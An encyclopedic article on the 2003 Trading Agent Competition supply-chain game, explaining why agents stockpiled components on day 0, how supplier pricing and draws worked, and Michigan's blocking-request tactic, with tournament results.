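# The Trading Agent Competition supply-chain game and first-day stockpiling

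## The competition and the rules of the supply-chain game

The Trading Agent Competition (TAC) is a series of research tournaments, begun in 2000, in which teams write software agents that trade against one another in simulated markets. In 2003 the organisers added a supply-chain management game, TAC SCM, in which six agents buy computer components, assemble PCs and sell them over 220 simulated days. Components were never cheaper than on the first day, day 0, so agents began ordering huge quantities then, before they had any information about customer demand. When most agents did this, the average agent tended to lose money. Estelle, Vorobeychik and colleagues, in *Strategic Interactions in the TAC 2003 Supply Chain Tournament*, describe a field headed toward a "self-destructive, mutually unprofitable equilibrium". The organisers changed the rules for 2004, but Kiekintveld, Vorobeychik and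 Wellman found that early buying still mattered that year. The organisers made a larger revision for 2005.

### The designers and their aims

In TAC's original travel game, agents bought flights, hotel rooms and entertainment for clients. Norman Sadeh conceived the supply-chain game in 2002, and Carnegie Mellon University built it with the Swedish Institute of Computer Science, which also ran the servers. *Pushing the Limits of Rational Agents* (Collins, Ketter and Sadeh, 2010) explains why the game was created. A real supply chain consists of many firms, each with its own interests, so nobody can optimise it from the centre, but much of the existing research took a central planner's viewpoint. The designers wanted agents that could manage risk and adapt to changing conditions while trading in two markets at once, with little information and against rivals doing the same.

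The designers also set requirements for the game itself. It had to be realistic enough to interest practitioners, general enough to represent many supply chains, and simple enough for a university team to enter. The rules had to encourage strategic behaviour and yet "be free of unintended exploitable weaknesses". Collins and Sadeh, who both helped design the game, concede in their article that the initial design offered "multiple opportunities for agents to manipulate the game in unintended ways".

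Estelle and colleagues, who entered an agent for the University of Michigan, see advantages in studying supply chains through a competition. Someone other than the investigator designs the problem, and nobody controls who enters or what they try. The simulation is also exactly specified, so a team can rerun it later under controlled conditions. One pitfall, according to Eriksson, Finne and Janson (2006) of the Swedish institute, is that entrants may care only about winning and not about testing any hypothesis.

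### Firms, parts and money

Six agents each run a PC manufacturer. They buy components from eight suppliers and sell PCs to a pool of simulated customers. The suppliers and customers follow fixed policies given in the game's specification, so only the agents choose strategies.

Each PC needs a CPU, a motherboard, memory and a hard disk. CPUs come in two brands, Pintel and IMD, and two speeds. Each brand fits only its own kind of motherboard. Memory and disks come in two sizes each. That makes ten components and, since the choice of CPU determines the motherboard, 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 PC models. Only one supplier makes each brand of CPU, while two suppliers make each of the other components. An agent that fails to get a particular CPU therefore cannot buy it elsewhere, and its stock of matching motherboards sits unused.

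Suppliers and agents both have limited capacity. Each supplier has a nominal output of 500 units a day of each of its two components, and its actual output fluctuates randomly around that figure. Each agent's factory has 2,000 production cycles a day, and a PC takes between five and seven of them (Pardoe and Stone, 2004, *TacTex-03*). If each PC takes six cycles, the six factories together can build about 2,000 PCs a day, which matches the suppliers' nominal output of 2,000 CPUs a day.

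The financial rules are lenient. According to *Toward the Development of an Intelligent Agent for the Supply Chain Management* (McMillen, 2003), a thesis finished weeks before the first tournament, an agent starts with an empty bank account, may go into debt without limit, and pays interest at a rate the server picks at random for each game. Warehouses have no size limit, holding stock costs nothing, and agents pay suppliers when the components arrive. An agent with no money can therefore order components for the whole year on its first day.

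When the game ends, the server ranks the agents by profit and counts unsold PCs and unused components as worth nothing. Collins and colleagues say this rule is meant to promote lean management by penalising agents that hoard more components than they need. The penalty applies only to stock left at the end, so an agent that bought too much does better to sell PCs at almost any price than to keep the parts.

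### One simulated day

A simulated day lasts 15 seconds, and a full game takes 55 minutes. Both markets use requests for quotes (RFQs). A buyer asks for a price on a given quantity delivered by a given date, the seller makes an offer, and the buyer accepts or declines.

1. The server sends the agent its messages. They contain the customers' new requests, the orders that the agent won with the previous day's bids, the suppliers' offers in reply to the previous day's requests, and notices of components delivered.
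2. The agent answers the suppliers' offers. A supplier that expects to meet a request in full offers the whole quantity on the date requested. Otherwise it proposes a smaller quantity on that date, or the full quantity on a later date, or both. The agent may take one of these or neither, though suppliers keep a record of refusals.
3. The agent sends new requests to suppliers, up to ten to each. If several agents have written to the same supplier, the supplier repeatedly picks an agent at random and deals with the next request on that agent's list, until none remain.
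4. The agent schedules its factory for the next day, using components it already holds.
5. The agent decides which finished PCs to ship against which customer orders. They reach the customer a day later.
6. The agent bids on the customers' new requests. Each one names a PC model, a quantity, a due date, a penalty for lateness and a reserve price, which is the most that the customer will pay. The lowest bid at or below the reserve price wins the order.

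The agent pays a penalty for each day an order is late. After five days the customer cancels, and the agent pays the maximum penalty and earns nothing from the order, as Amy Greenwald explains in her *Editor's Note* (2004) to a SIGecom Exchanges special issue on the first tournament. Suppliers can also deliver late, because their output varies, but they never deliver early.

Agents cannot see one another's bids, stock or orders to suppliers. Each day the server reports only the highest and lowest price at which each PC model sold the day before, and every twenty days it issues a summary of quantities and average prices across the market. If five agents have each bought a year's worth of disks, the sixth can only infer this from the offers it gets from suppliers and from later PC prices.

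### Random demand

The total profit available in a game depends heavily on how many PCs customers want, and this varies a great deal. Kiekintveld, Wellman and colleagues, in *Distributed Feedback Control for Decision Making on Supply Chains*, give the process in full. The underlying level of demand, Q, is the average number of customer requests per day. At the start of each game the server draws it uniformly between 80 and 320. After that it changes daily according to a trend τ, which itself drifts:

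Q(tomorrow) = τ(today) × Q(today), held between 80 and 320

τ(tomorrow) = τ(today) + ε, held between 0.95 and 1/0.95

The trend starts at 1, which means no change, and ε is a new random number each day between −0.01 and 0.01. These small changes add up in the trend, and the trend's effect on demand compounds daily. If the trend stays at 0.95, demand falls from its maximum to its minimum in about 27 days. Agents see only the day's count of requests, not Q itself. The server draws this count from a Poisson distribution with mean Q, so when Q is 200, the count typically differs from it by about 14.

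Each request is for between 1 and 20 PCs, or 10.5 on average. Demand therefore ranges from 840 to 3,360 PCs a day, while the factories can build about 2,000 a day. Customers' reserve prices are spread evenly between 0.75 and 1.25 times the PC's base price, which is the sum of its components' catalogue prices. Every customer will buy at 0.75 times the base price, and half will buy at the base price. Kiekintveld and colleagues calculated where prices would settle in an idealised steady market with this demand and the suppliers' pricing rule. They found a price level of about 0.71 of base at the lowest demand and about 0.97 at the highest.

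The ups and downs in demand don't cancel out over 220 days. Estelle and colleagues simulated the demand process 200,000 times and found that the average number of requests per day had a mean of 196 across runs, with a standard deviation of 77.4. If the server instead picked one number between 80 and 320 at random and kept it for the whole game, the standard deviation would be smaller, about 69. The spread is wide because the trend has momentum, so demand tends to reach one of its limits and stay near it. It stays longer near the lower limit, because the same percentage change is a smaller number of requests when demand is low. Many games therefore have high or low demand nearly throughout, and low-demand games are somewhat more common.

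An agent deciding what to order on day 0 has no evidence about which sort of game it is in, because the first customer requests arrive on the second day, after the first requests to suppliers have gone out. The suppliers' offers also arrive on the second day, so the agent can look at the first batch of customer requests before it decides which offers to accept. Pardoe and Stone tested the value of this first count in simulation and found that games with low initial demand had significantly fewer requests in total than games that started high. But the count gives almost no information about the trend, which always begins neutral and develops over the following weeks, so an agent that commits on the second day to components for the whole game still takes a large risk.

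An agent that buys throughout the game can do much better than this. The Michigan agent, Deep Maize, kept a probability for each of 2,651 combinations of demand level and trend, updated them all after each day's count, and used them to forecast demand. The designers hoped to see this kind of forecasting, but it is of little use to an agent that has already bought everything.

### Strategies, equilibria and mechanisms

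A small invented example can introduce the game theory terms needed to say whether early ordering was a mistake or a sensible response to the rules. Two manufacturers, A and B, each choose between ordering early and waiting until they have seen some demand. The table gives their profits in millions of dollars, with A's first.

| | B waits | B orders early |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
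| A orders early | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A strategy profile lists the strategy each player uses, such as "A waits, B orders early". A Nash equilibrium is a profile in which no player can gain by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. The only equilibrium here is for both players to order early. Ordering early earns A 4 instead of 3 if B waits, and 1 instead of 0 if B orders early, and the same holds for B. Yet both would earn more if both waited, 3 each instead of 1, so an equilibrium can be bad for all the players even when each one acts rationally.

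Estimated profits are never exact, so researchers also use a looser notion, the ε-Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than ε by switching strategies. Both firms waiting is an ε-Nash equilibrium for ε = 1 million, because that is the most either could gain by ordering early. Players may also randomise between pure strategies, for instance by ordering early in 80% of games. This is called a mixed strategy, and equilibria can consist of mixed strategies too.

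The mechanism is the set of rules that turns the players' choices into outcomes. Suppose the organiser of this game charges 2 million for an early order. Ordering early now yields 2 million if the rival waits and −1 million if the rival also orders early, while waiting still yields 3 million and 0. Waiting is better in both cases, so the only equilibrium is that both firms wait. The fee changes the outcome even though the firms are the same and still care only about profit. Choosing rules to produce such effects is called mechanism design, and the organisers of TAC SCM ended up doing it in 2004.

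The real game is too complicated to write down in a table, because each strategy is an entire program that makes several kinds of decision every day, and profits depend on random demand. Researchers can instead pick two or three strategies, simulate many games for each profile, and put the average profits in the table. All six agents face identical conditions, so only the number playing each strategy matters. Two strategies give seven distinct profiles, and three give 28.

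### The tournament

Twenty teams entered in 2003, nearly all from universities. Estelle and colleagues report that a qualifying round from 16 to 27 June served mainly for debugging and eliminated nobody. Two seeding rounds followed in July, with each agent playing 60 games in the first and 66 in the second. Two agents dropped out after the first seeding round because of low scores or inactivity, and the other 18 went on to the semifinals.

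The semifinals and the final took place from 11 to 13 August at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in Acapulco, Mexico, although most agents ran on machines at their home institutions and connected to the servers over the Internet. In the first semifinal, the 18 agents were split into two heats of nine. Each heat had nine games, with six agents in each game, and its top six agents advanced. The second semifinal mixed these 12 agents into two new heats of six, so an agent could face quite different opponents from one day to the next. The top three in each heat reached the final.

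Teams could rewrite their agents between rounds, even overnight in Acapulco. For a later year's competition, the University of Texas at Austin's *About the TAC SCM competition* states that any adaptation during a single day's games had to be automatic. In 2003, teams had about eight weeks between the first qualifying game and the final, and they used that time to study each other. The server recorded every request, offer, bid and production schedule, and released the complete log after each game. Rivals couldn't see a manufacturer's day-0 purchases during play, but they could look them up an hour later.

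## Why components were cheapest on the first day

In 2003 suppliers based their prices on how much of their future capacity was still free. A fully booked supplier charged the base price, which is the component's catalogue price, and a supplier with no orders charged half of it. On day 0 no supplier had orders for any date in the coming year, so every component was at its lowest price, whatever the quantity or delivery date.

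### The price formula

Suppose an agent asks a supplier on day d for components to arrive i days later. The supplier's price per unit, as Estelle and colleagues give it, was:

price = b − 0.5 × b × κ / (500 × i)

Here b is the base price, 500 × i is the supplier's nominal output of the component over those i days, and κ (kappa) is the part of that output not committed to existing orders. The fraction is therefore the uncommitted share of the supplier's capacity up to the delivery date.

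On day 0 there are no existing orders, so κ equals 500 × i and the free fraction of capacity equals 1. The price is then b − 0.5b, or half the base price, for every delivery date. It could never go lower, because the free fraction could not exceed 1. Although a supplier's actual output fluctuated, suppliers assumed nominal output when they projected their capacity, according to Kiekintveld, Wellman and colleagues in *Value-Driven Procurement in the TAC Supply Chain Game*.

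For example, an agent might request a component with a base price of 1,000 for delivery in 30 days. Nominal output over that period is 15,000 units.

| Capacity still free | Share | Price per unit |
|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | all | 500 |
| 7,500 | half | 750 |
| 0 | none | 1,000 |

The last row is a limiting case, in which the supplier has no free capacity before the delivery date and must propose a later one.

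The formula does not include order size, so on day 0 an agent paid the same unit price for 10,000 disks as for ten. Prices in the 2003 final fit this account. Kiekintveld and colleagues found that WhiteBear, a Cornell University agent that bought only on day 0, paid an average of 0.500 times the base price. Four finalists also bought components on the next two days, at averages between 0.66 and 0.85 times the base price. For the rest of the game, the five finalists still buying paid averages between 0.63 and 0.80 times the base price.

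Customers' reserve prices were well above the day-0 cost of parts. For one of the 16 PC models, the parts had a combined base price of $1,850 but cost $925 on day 0. Customers' reserve prices for that model were 0.75 to 1.25 times the base price, or about $1,388 to $2,313, so even the lowest was 50% more than the parts had cost. An agent that had paid the full $1,850 could cover its costs with only half of the customers. Cheap parts did not guarantee a profit, though, because the lowest bid won each order and agents with too many PCs could bid far below the reserve price.

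### Drawing lots for delivery dates

Each supplier picked an agent at random before answering each request, so whose requests it reached first was a matter of luck. An agent's ten requests also had to cover both of the supplier's components, so there were usually about five for each.

When a supplier made an offer, it reserved the capacity to fulfil it, so requests drawn later could use only what was left. The agent received the offer the next day and had to accept or decline it that day. Declining freed the capacity, but the supplier had already given the other agents later delivery dates.

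Suppose all six agents ask one supplier on day 0 for 8,800 units of the same disk, as soon as possible. At 500 units a day, each request takes 17.6 days of output. Leaving aside a day or two for negotiation and shipping, the supplier would complete the orders on these days:

| Place in the draw | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order complete by day | 18 | 36 | 53 | 71 | 88 | 106 |

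The sixth agent waits nearly three months longer than the first for the same goods at the same price. Pardoe and Stone state that every offer in reply to a day-0 request was at half the base price, and WhiteBear's average is consistent with this. Capacity a supplier reserved earlier the same day evidently did not count against κ, so the draw affected when the parts arrived but not their price.

Late parts meant lost production because an agent couldn't save unused factory time. An agent without disks could build nothing and wasted 2,000 production cycles each day, enough for about 364 PCs at the average of 5.5 cycles each that McMillen calculated. Each supplier held its own draw, which evened out some of the luck, but every PC needed four matching parts. An agent might come first in the draw for Pintel CPUs and last at both suppliers of Pintel motherboards. It would then own thousands of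 CPUs that it couldn't use for months.

The figure of 8,800 comes from TacTex-03, the University of Texas agent that Pardoe and Stone built. For each component, it sent every supplier requests for 8,800, 4,400, 2,200, 1,100 and 550 units, all due at once. The largest came first because the supplier would reach that request soonest. The requests total 17,050 units, so six agents sending the same list would have asked each supplier for 102,300 units, about 205 days of its output in a 220-day game. Pardoe and Stone saw an offer to deliver 8,800 components a few days before the end of a game.

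### How much the draw mattered

In *Analysis and Design of Supply-Driven Strategies in TAC SCM* (2004), Ketter, Kryzhnyaya and colleagues at the University of Minnesota measured how these first-day offers affected profit. They defined each agent's delay as the average delivery date of its day-0 components, weighted by value at base prices. They applied this measure to a high-demand game, with about 300 customer requests a day, in which three of the six agents were versions of the team's own MinneTAC.

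| Agent | Discount on day-0 orders ($M) | Delay measure (days) | Final profit ($M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabaluka (Minnesota) | 59.2 | 73.6 | 31.2 |
| RedAgent | 57.4 | 91.9 | 30.7 |
| arnoch | 21.1 | 92.4 | 23.2 |
| MinneTAC (Minnesota) | 47.7 | 102.4 | 20.8 |
| team2 | 1.0 | 51.4 | 8.9 |
| Eini (Minnesota) | 36.1 | 119.6 | 7.9 |

The three Minnesota agents are the most informative, because each sent day-0 requests for components worth the same amount, $142.9 million at base prices. Suppliers offered to deliver $57.9 million of this on the requested dates to Tabaluka, $28.3 million to MinneTAC and $21.2 million to Eini. The three agents' profits were in the same order. Tabaluka used a different method for pricing its PCs, which could explain part of its lead, but MinneTAC and Eini used the same method and their profits still differed by $12.9 million. This is only one game, and other random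 events also affected the result.

For four of the six agents, the day-0 discount was larger than their entire profit, so they would have lost money if they had paid base price for the same components and done everything else the same.

Ketter and colleagues also analysed 40 games from a contest in Pittsburgh in October 2003, the 20 with the highest demand and the 20 with the lowest. The correlation between an agent's final bank balance and the amount it ordered on the first day was 0.54 in the high-demand games and −0.32 in the low-demand games. In the low-demand games, agents whose components arrived later tended to do better, with a correlation of 0.39 between delay and final balance. For the high-demand games, Ketter and colleagues report a coefficient for delay of .03456, which is close to zero, but they describe the relationship as strong, so they probably meant −0.3456.

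They conclude that the suppliers' first replies are enough to predict the winner of a high-demand game, but their figures support a weaker claim. A correlation of 0.54 means differences in first-day volume account for about 29% of the variation in final balances. Volume depended on strategy as well as luck, since some agents asked for far more than others.

### The reputation rule

Because suppliers reserved capacity for every offer, agents could also abuse the system in another way. An agent could request 50,000 disks, which would tie up 100 days of a supplier's output, and decline the offer the next day without paying anything. Rivals later in the draw would meanwhile have received offers for delivery more than three months away.

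According to Estelle and colleagues, the designers foresaw this, discussed it at length, and added a reputation mechanism to deter it. If an agent refused a supplier's offers, the supplier gave that agent's later requests lower priority.

This penalty was weak against an agent that needed few components after day 0. The Michigan team judged that priority on later days might not matter much, since most agents were concentrating on the first day. The rule also did not discourage an agent from ordering an enormous quantity and accepting all of it, and if anything favoured doing so. TacTex-03 asked for the most it could need, looked at the first customer requests, and then declined the components it estimated it could not use. This was more cautious than accepting everything, but declining components put its reputation at risk, which accepting everything would not have done.

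### Why each agent had reason to order early

An agent whose five rivals buy components gradually can order on day 0, get its parts at half the base price, and then underbid rivals that paid more. Storage is free, payment is due only on delivery, and the agent can borrow without limit, so its only serious risk is failing to sell all the PCs at a profit.

Waiting becomes more expensive if rival agents order early. Suppose their orders have filled a supplier's capacity up to day 100. On day 10, another agent asks for a component with a base price of 1,000, to arrive on day 160. The supplier's nominal output over those 150 days is 75,000 units, but only the last 60 days are free, which leaves 30,000 units, or 40%. The price is 1,000 − 500 × 0.4 = 800. On day 0, the same component would have cost 500. The supplier also couldn't deliver the part by day 60, because its capacity is full until day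 100.

Estelle and colleagues describe how this could escalate, with agents sending larger and larger day-0 requests until each was asking for everything it expected to use in the whole game. Larger requests also made an agent's supply depend more on the draw. If six agents each ask for 500 units, a supplier can serve them all in six days, but if each asks for 8,800, one agent receives the supplier's entire output for more than two weeks before the next receives anything.

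By ordering early, agents gave up the chance to adjust to demand. If the six agents together bought all the CPUs that suppliers could make in a game (2,000 a day for 220 days), they would have enough for 440,000 PCs. If demand then stayed at its minimum, customers would want only about 185,000 PCs. The agents could not return the leftover CPUs, which would be worth nothing when the game ended.

Once agents have paid for or ordered their components, each has reason to cut its PC prices. TacTex-03, for example, based the cost of using a component on its replacement cost, and set that cost to zero if it had enough stock to last until the end of the game. This makes sense for a single agent, because money already spent should not affect its next bid. But when several agents with surplus parts all bid this way, PC prices can fall far below what the agents paid for the parts.

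Ketter and colleagues describe a game in which customers made about 99 requests a day and most PCs sold for far less than 75% of their base price. All six agents lost between $10.4 million and $39.8 million.

The profit from early ordering was also limited. The more parts rivals had already bought, the more PCs they would try to sell, and the less an additional stockpile was worth. The price rule alone therefore did not determine whether an agent should stockpile when most of the others did. Estelle and colleagues later estimated the answer by simulation.

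### What people foresaw

McMillen came close to predicting the problem in his thesis, dated 9 May 2003, about five weeks before the qualifying round. He gives the price formula and recommends requesting components far in advance to get the largest discounts. He also points out that an agent lucky in the draw could monopolise a component by placing an extremely large order on the first day. It could then charge customers their full reserve price for any PC that needed the component. If it secured an entire class of parts, such as all the CPUs, no rival could build PCs.

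But his main reason for ordering early was that he expected components to be scarce. He counted 500 components a day for each supplier, so he calculated that suppliers could support only about 1,000 PCs a day. In the tournament each supplier made 500 a day of each of its two components, enough for 2,000 PCs. Because he expected suppliers to have little free capacity, he thought an agent was unlikely to get the full 50% discount. He overlooked that on day 0 all capacity was free and every agent could get the full discount.

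McMillen also had less reason to worry about overproduction. In the draft rules he was using, customers' reserve prices were two to three times the base price, so an agent that bid the reserve price would make money even if it had paid full price for its parts. The tournament removed that margin by setting reserve prices at 0.75 to 1.25 times the base price.

McMillen did notice a similar problem in TAC's older travel game. He cites M. He and N. Jennings, who built the agent SouthamptonTAC, on the risks of buying many flights at the start. Agents that did this performed well when few others did the same. When three or more did it, hotel prices tended to be very high, and agents that had waited did better. McMillen took this to mean that the best strategy might be to do the opposite of the majority, and he wondered whether the same would hold in the supply-chain game.

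After the tournament, the Michigan team wrote that it had expected other teams to notice the advantage of ordering on day 0. Its own agent treated day 0 like any other day in the preliminary rounds because it did not want to encourage the practice. Pardoe and Stone mention proposals to change the pricing rule, but the organisers kept it for the first competition.

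## Stockpiling and blocking in the 2003 tournament

Stockpiling began in the tournament's first qualifying game, when TacTex-03 asked every supplier for 8,000 units of each component on day 0. That was enough for 32,000 PCs, about 40% of what one factory could build in a game. By the second seeding round, in July, most agents were stockpiling. In August, the six agents in one semifinal heat all stockpiled and lost an average of $17.51 million each per game. Michigan's Deep Maize responded with a blocking request, one so large that a supplier could make no useful offer to agents drawn after it on day 0. The agents as a group made money in both heats where Deep Maize did this, but the tournament had too few games to show how much of the profit came from blocking.

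### How stockpiling spread

The Michigan team first noticed early buying in the bank balance of Jackaroo, an agent from the University of Western Sydney. The balance climbed steadily but dropped sharply whenever Jackaroo paid for a large delivery it had ordered in the first seven days of the game. TacTex placed its large orders on day 0. Estelle and colleagues later examined the logs of the early games and identified TacTex as the first agent to stockpile aggressively on that day, though many others bought modest amounts.

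TacTex won the qualifying round with an average profit of $33.65 million a game. RedAgent, from McGill University, came second with $15.09 million. Pardoe and Stone, who built TacTex, attribute its lead partly to its being among the first agents to order this way.

During the first seeding round, the Michigan team noticed that five successful agents ordered very large quantities on day 0 and very little afterward. The table gives their average profits per game, in millions of dollars, up to the second semifinal.

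| Agent | Qualifying | Seeding 1 | Seeding 2 | Semifinal 1 | Semifinal 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TacTex | 33.65 | 32.66 | 32.97 | 1.85 | −15.54 |
| RedAgent | 15.09 | 24.57 | 29.52 | 12.75 | 25.09 |
| Botticelli | 13.88 | 17.29 | 28.03 | 5.69 | −4.83 |
| Jackaroo | 14.89 | 35.55 | 19.23 | out | – |
| UMBCTAC | −13.94 | 30.16 | 10.23 | 10.78 | −29.91 |

Jackaroo went out in the first semifinal, where network trouble at the conference venue hampered agents running on site.

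Nine agents finished above Deep Maize in the second seeding round, and Estelle and colleagues verified that all nine stockpiled on day 0. Yet nobody had mentioned stockpiling on the competition's message boards, and Estelle and colleagues suggest that entrants may have recognised how sensitive the subject was.

Keeping quiet about the method did not keep it secret, because teams could watch each other play. Dong, Tai and colleagues (2004) report in *HarTAC* that many teams ran their agents on public game servers in the months before the competition, and that their own Harvard agent owed much to what they learned there. Their diagram of the agent lists three items for the start of a game: "Day 0 Buyout", "Sabotage" and "Counter". By sabotage they meant preventing competitors from reaching a steady, profitable way of operating. So the Michigan team was not the only one thinking about how to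 disrupt its rivals. It also compiled detailed dossiers on how each rival bought components on day 0.

Stockpilers tended to earn very high profits when demand was high and to lose money when it was low, and on average they did much better than agents that did not stockpile. Pardoe and Stone found that TacTex lost less in low-demand games once it adjusted its orders to the first batch of customer requests. It still did badly when demand started high and then fell a long way.

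Pardoe and Stone also give a reason to distrust the early scores. Most games in the preliminary rounds included some agents that could not compete with stockpilers, and sometimes an agent was missing. A stockpiler in such a game had fewer serious rivals for customers and could sell its PCs more easily. They expected stockpiling to be much riskier once all six agents were strong.

The seeding results are consistent with this. The 18 agents that played in both rounds averaged $8.3 million in the first and $8.8 million in the second, so the field as a whole did not earn less as stockpiling spread. Teams were also fixing faults in their agents during these weeks, which may have hidden some of the damage. The heavy losses came in the semifinals, after the weaker agents had been eliminated.

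### How the leading agents bought components

All the leading agents bought on day 0, but they differed in what they did afterwards.

For the rest of the game, TacTex used a separate method. It tried to keep at least 750 of each CPU and 1,500 of every other component in stock, and it projected its stock 50 days ahead to see when it would fall short. It used spare requests to ask for single components on various days and find the cheapest supplier and date. A supplier's price depends on its free capacity, so a quote of 75% of the base price for delivery in 20 days means that half of the supplier's nominal output over those days, or 5,000 units, is still free. TacTex accepted an offer only if it expected the parts to add more to its profit than they cost.

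RedAgent consisted of many simple agents that traded with one another in internal markets. *An Analysis of RedAgent’s Market-based Appoach to Supply Chain Management* (Zawadzki, 2005) compares one of these markets, which allocated PCs, to a scheduling problem. RedAgent ordered more of a component when its stock fell below a threshold, and Kiekintveld and colleagues report that it did not reject offers because of their price. It also stockpiled on a large scale. In the high-demand game that Ketter and colleagues analysed, its day-0 requests covered components worth $132.0 million at base prices, nearly as much as each of the Minnesota agents requested.

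Cheap parts on day 0 also influenced what the designers of Brown University's Botticelli worked on. Benisch, Greenwald and colleagues write in *Botticelli* that they put little emphasis on procurement because early component prices were "negligible". They concentrated on bidding for customer orders and scheduling the factory, and assumed an unlimited stock of components when they tested their bidding methods. "Negligible" is an exaggeration, since half the base price was still a large expense, and Botticelli kept buying during the game. But Kiekintveld and colleagues also suspect that day 0 led many teams to neglect buying in the rest of the game. If so, the pricing rule made the game worse at its purpose, which was to test supply-chain management.

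PackaTAC, from North Carolina State University, relied least on day-0 purchases. *PackaTAC* (Dahlgren and Wurman, 2004) describes a conservative agent that kept little stock, tried to keep its factory fully occupied, and never bid on more orders than it could handle. Like RedAgent, it reordered when stock fell below a threshold. PackaTAC lost an average of $5.71 million in the second seeding round and entered the semifinals as one of the lowest seeds. In the first semifinal, it finished first in a heat that included TacTex, RedAgent and Botticelli, with $18.31 million.

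Free storage encouraged even Harvard's HarTAC, which kept buying throughout the game, to hold large stocks. Dong and colleagues reasoned that cheap stock did no harm unless some of it remained unsold at the end. They therefore set a stock limit for each component other than CPUs of about 160 units, roughly one day's use at full production, for every day left in the game. They scaled this limit down when the agent was selling less than its factory could make. With 200 days left and sales matching full production, HarTAC could hold 32,000 units of a single kind of disk before it stopped buying.

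### Deep Maize's blocking request

Deep Maize's designers had particular reason to dislike the trend because early buying made their demand forecasts much less useful. After much deliberation, Estelle and colleagues decided that the only way to stop the rush was to get in front of the other agents' day-0 requests at each supplier, a tactic they called preemption.

1. On day 0, Deep Maize asks for 85,000 units of each component that the supplier makes, all due on day 30. This is 170 days of nominal output, or 77% of the 110,000 units that the supplier can make in a whole game.
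2. The supplier cannot meet the date, so it makes two offers. One is a partial delivery on day 30. Allowing two days for negotiation and shipping, the supplier has 28 days of production before then, so this offer can be for 14,000 units at most. The other offer is for all 85,000 units on the earliest possible date, which is day 172 or later.
3. The supplier reserves capacity for the offers at once. Agents drawn later that day can get nothing from it before about day 172, when fewer than 50 days of the game remain.
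4. On day 1, Deep Maize accepts the partial delivery, which means declining the full order. The supplier can now sell the remaining capacity again, but the other agents have already had their replies to the day-0 requests.
5. The supplier records the refusal, and Deep Maize's later requests get lower priority.

Deep Maize was also stockpiling. If it came first in the draw at every supplier, it would receive 14,000 units of every component from each of them at half price, enough for 56,000 PCs, or about 70% of what its factory could build in a game. Estelle and colleagues considered this a large quantity, but one the agent could use up. But Kiekintveld and colleagues show a tournament game in which a very large delivery arrived around day 30, and Deep Maize needed more than 50 days to bring its stock back to its target level.

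One of the block's two weaknesses was that it could not affect requests the supplier had already processed. Completing 85,000 units takes 170 of the game's 220 days, so if earlier requests had taken more than 50 days of output, or 25,000 units, the supplier could not offer the full quantity and had no reason to reserve capacity for it. Three agents asking for 8,800 units each, as TacTex did in its first request for every component, would have defeated the block if the supplier had drawn all three requests before Deep Maize's.

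The second weakness was that the block lasted only one day. The Michigan team assumed that this would be enough, because prices after day 0 were less attractive. But suppose a supplier has 27,000 units on order, about the average in the final. If an agent asks again once Deep Maize has released the capacity, for delivery in 150 days, 48,000 of the supplier's 75,000 units are free. A component with a base price of 1,000 then costs 1,000 − 500 × 0.64 = 680, which is 36% more than on day 0 but still well below the base price. Pardoe and Stone note that agents could have defended themselves by repeating their first-day requests on the following days, but TacTex did not do this.

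The prices Deep Maize paid give no sign that the refusals hurt it. In the final, it paid an average of 0.630 times the base price from day 3 to the end of the game, which only Botticelli matched. Lower priority could also have delayed its deliveries, which average prices would not show.

### When the team used it

Deep Maize had deliberately not stockpiled in the preliminary rounds. Once its designers had the blocking request, they had to decide when to use it. They were reasonably confident of finishing in the top six of nine in the first semifinal without blocking, so they gave Deep Maize a moderate form of day-0 stockpiling instead. Other agents increased their day-0 orders, and Deep Maize came fourth in its heat with $10.51 million, which its designers did not consider a strong result.

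Deep Maize finished fourth, which put it in a heat with the top three agents from the other group: PackaTAC, Pennsylvania State University's PSUTAC, and RedAgent. The team spent the next few hours activating the blocking request. It had never tried the tactic against other teams' agents and had only intuition about what would happen.

On the morning of 12 August, the team watched the first game and saw the large delivery arrive as planned. Shortly after the middle of the game, someone wrote in the competition's chatroom, "why we can't get hard disks?" The message also asked how the server handled purchase requests and whether an administrator was present. At least one team had evidently assumed that suppliers would fill its day-0 requests.

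Rivals had little time to adapt to the tactic. The other finalists could have found the 85,000-unit requests in the game logs that evening, but the final began the next day. Pardoe and Stone, whose agent had played in the other heat, write that the tactic surprised them.

### Results of the five heats

The table covers the two heats of each semifinal and the final. Day-0 orders are the average number of units of one component that agents ordered from one supplier in response to day-0 requests, totaled across all six agents and all delivery dates. The next column gives this number as a share of the 110,000 units that a supplier can nominally make in a game.

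| Heat | Did Deep Maize play? | Games | Day-0 orders (units) | Share of capacity | Average profit per agent ($M) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semifinal 1, heat 1 | No | 9 | 59,390 | 54% | 2.97 |
| Semifinal 1, heat 2 | Yes, without blocking | 9 | 46,989 | 43% | −3.05 |
| Semifinal 2, heat 1 | Yes, with blocking | 8 | 27,377 | 25% | 7.02 |
| Semifinal 2, heat 2 | No | 9 | 70,744 | 64% | −17.51 |
| Final | Yes, with blocking | 16 | 27,172 | 25% | 4.05 |

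The difference is greatest between the two heats of the second semifinal, which took place on the same day. In the heat without Deep Maize, agents committed 64% of a supplier's capacity for the whole game, or 141 days of output, before they had seen more than one day of customer requests. In the heat with blocking, they committed 25%, or about 55 days.

Pardoe and Stone report that all six agents stockpiled in the unblocked heat, and that the result of a game depended heavily on the suppliers' draw. Agents rarely had enough components to start production before about day 50, and often one of them still could not build anything on day 100. In some games, TacTex received its first large delivery from a supplier near the end. It would lack one component for much of the game and finish with far too much of another. Every agent lost money on average, from $4.83 million a game for Botticelli to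 $29.91 million for UMBCTAC.

In the blocked heat, RedAgent earned $25.09 million a game, Deep Maize $15.28 million and PackaTAC $8.70 million. PSUTAC and Uppsala University's TAC-o-matic lost money. HarTAC's official average was a loss of $32.95 million, but that includes a $364 million loss in one game in which its connection dropped. Without that game, it averaged a profit of $8.46 million. Estelle and colleagues leave the game out of their analysis, so the table shows only eight games for this heat.

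### How much of this was due to blocking

Estelle and colleagues pooled games from all five heats and found that agents averaged a profit of $3.97 million with blocking and a loss of $4.02 million without it. They describe the difference as only marginally significant statistically, because they had few games and profits varied widely.

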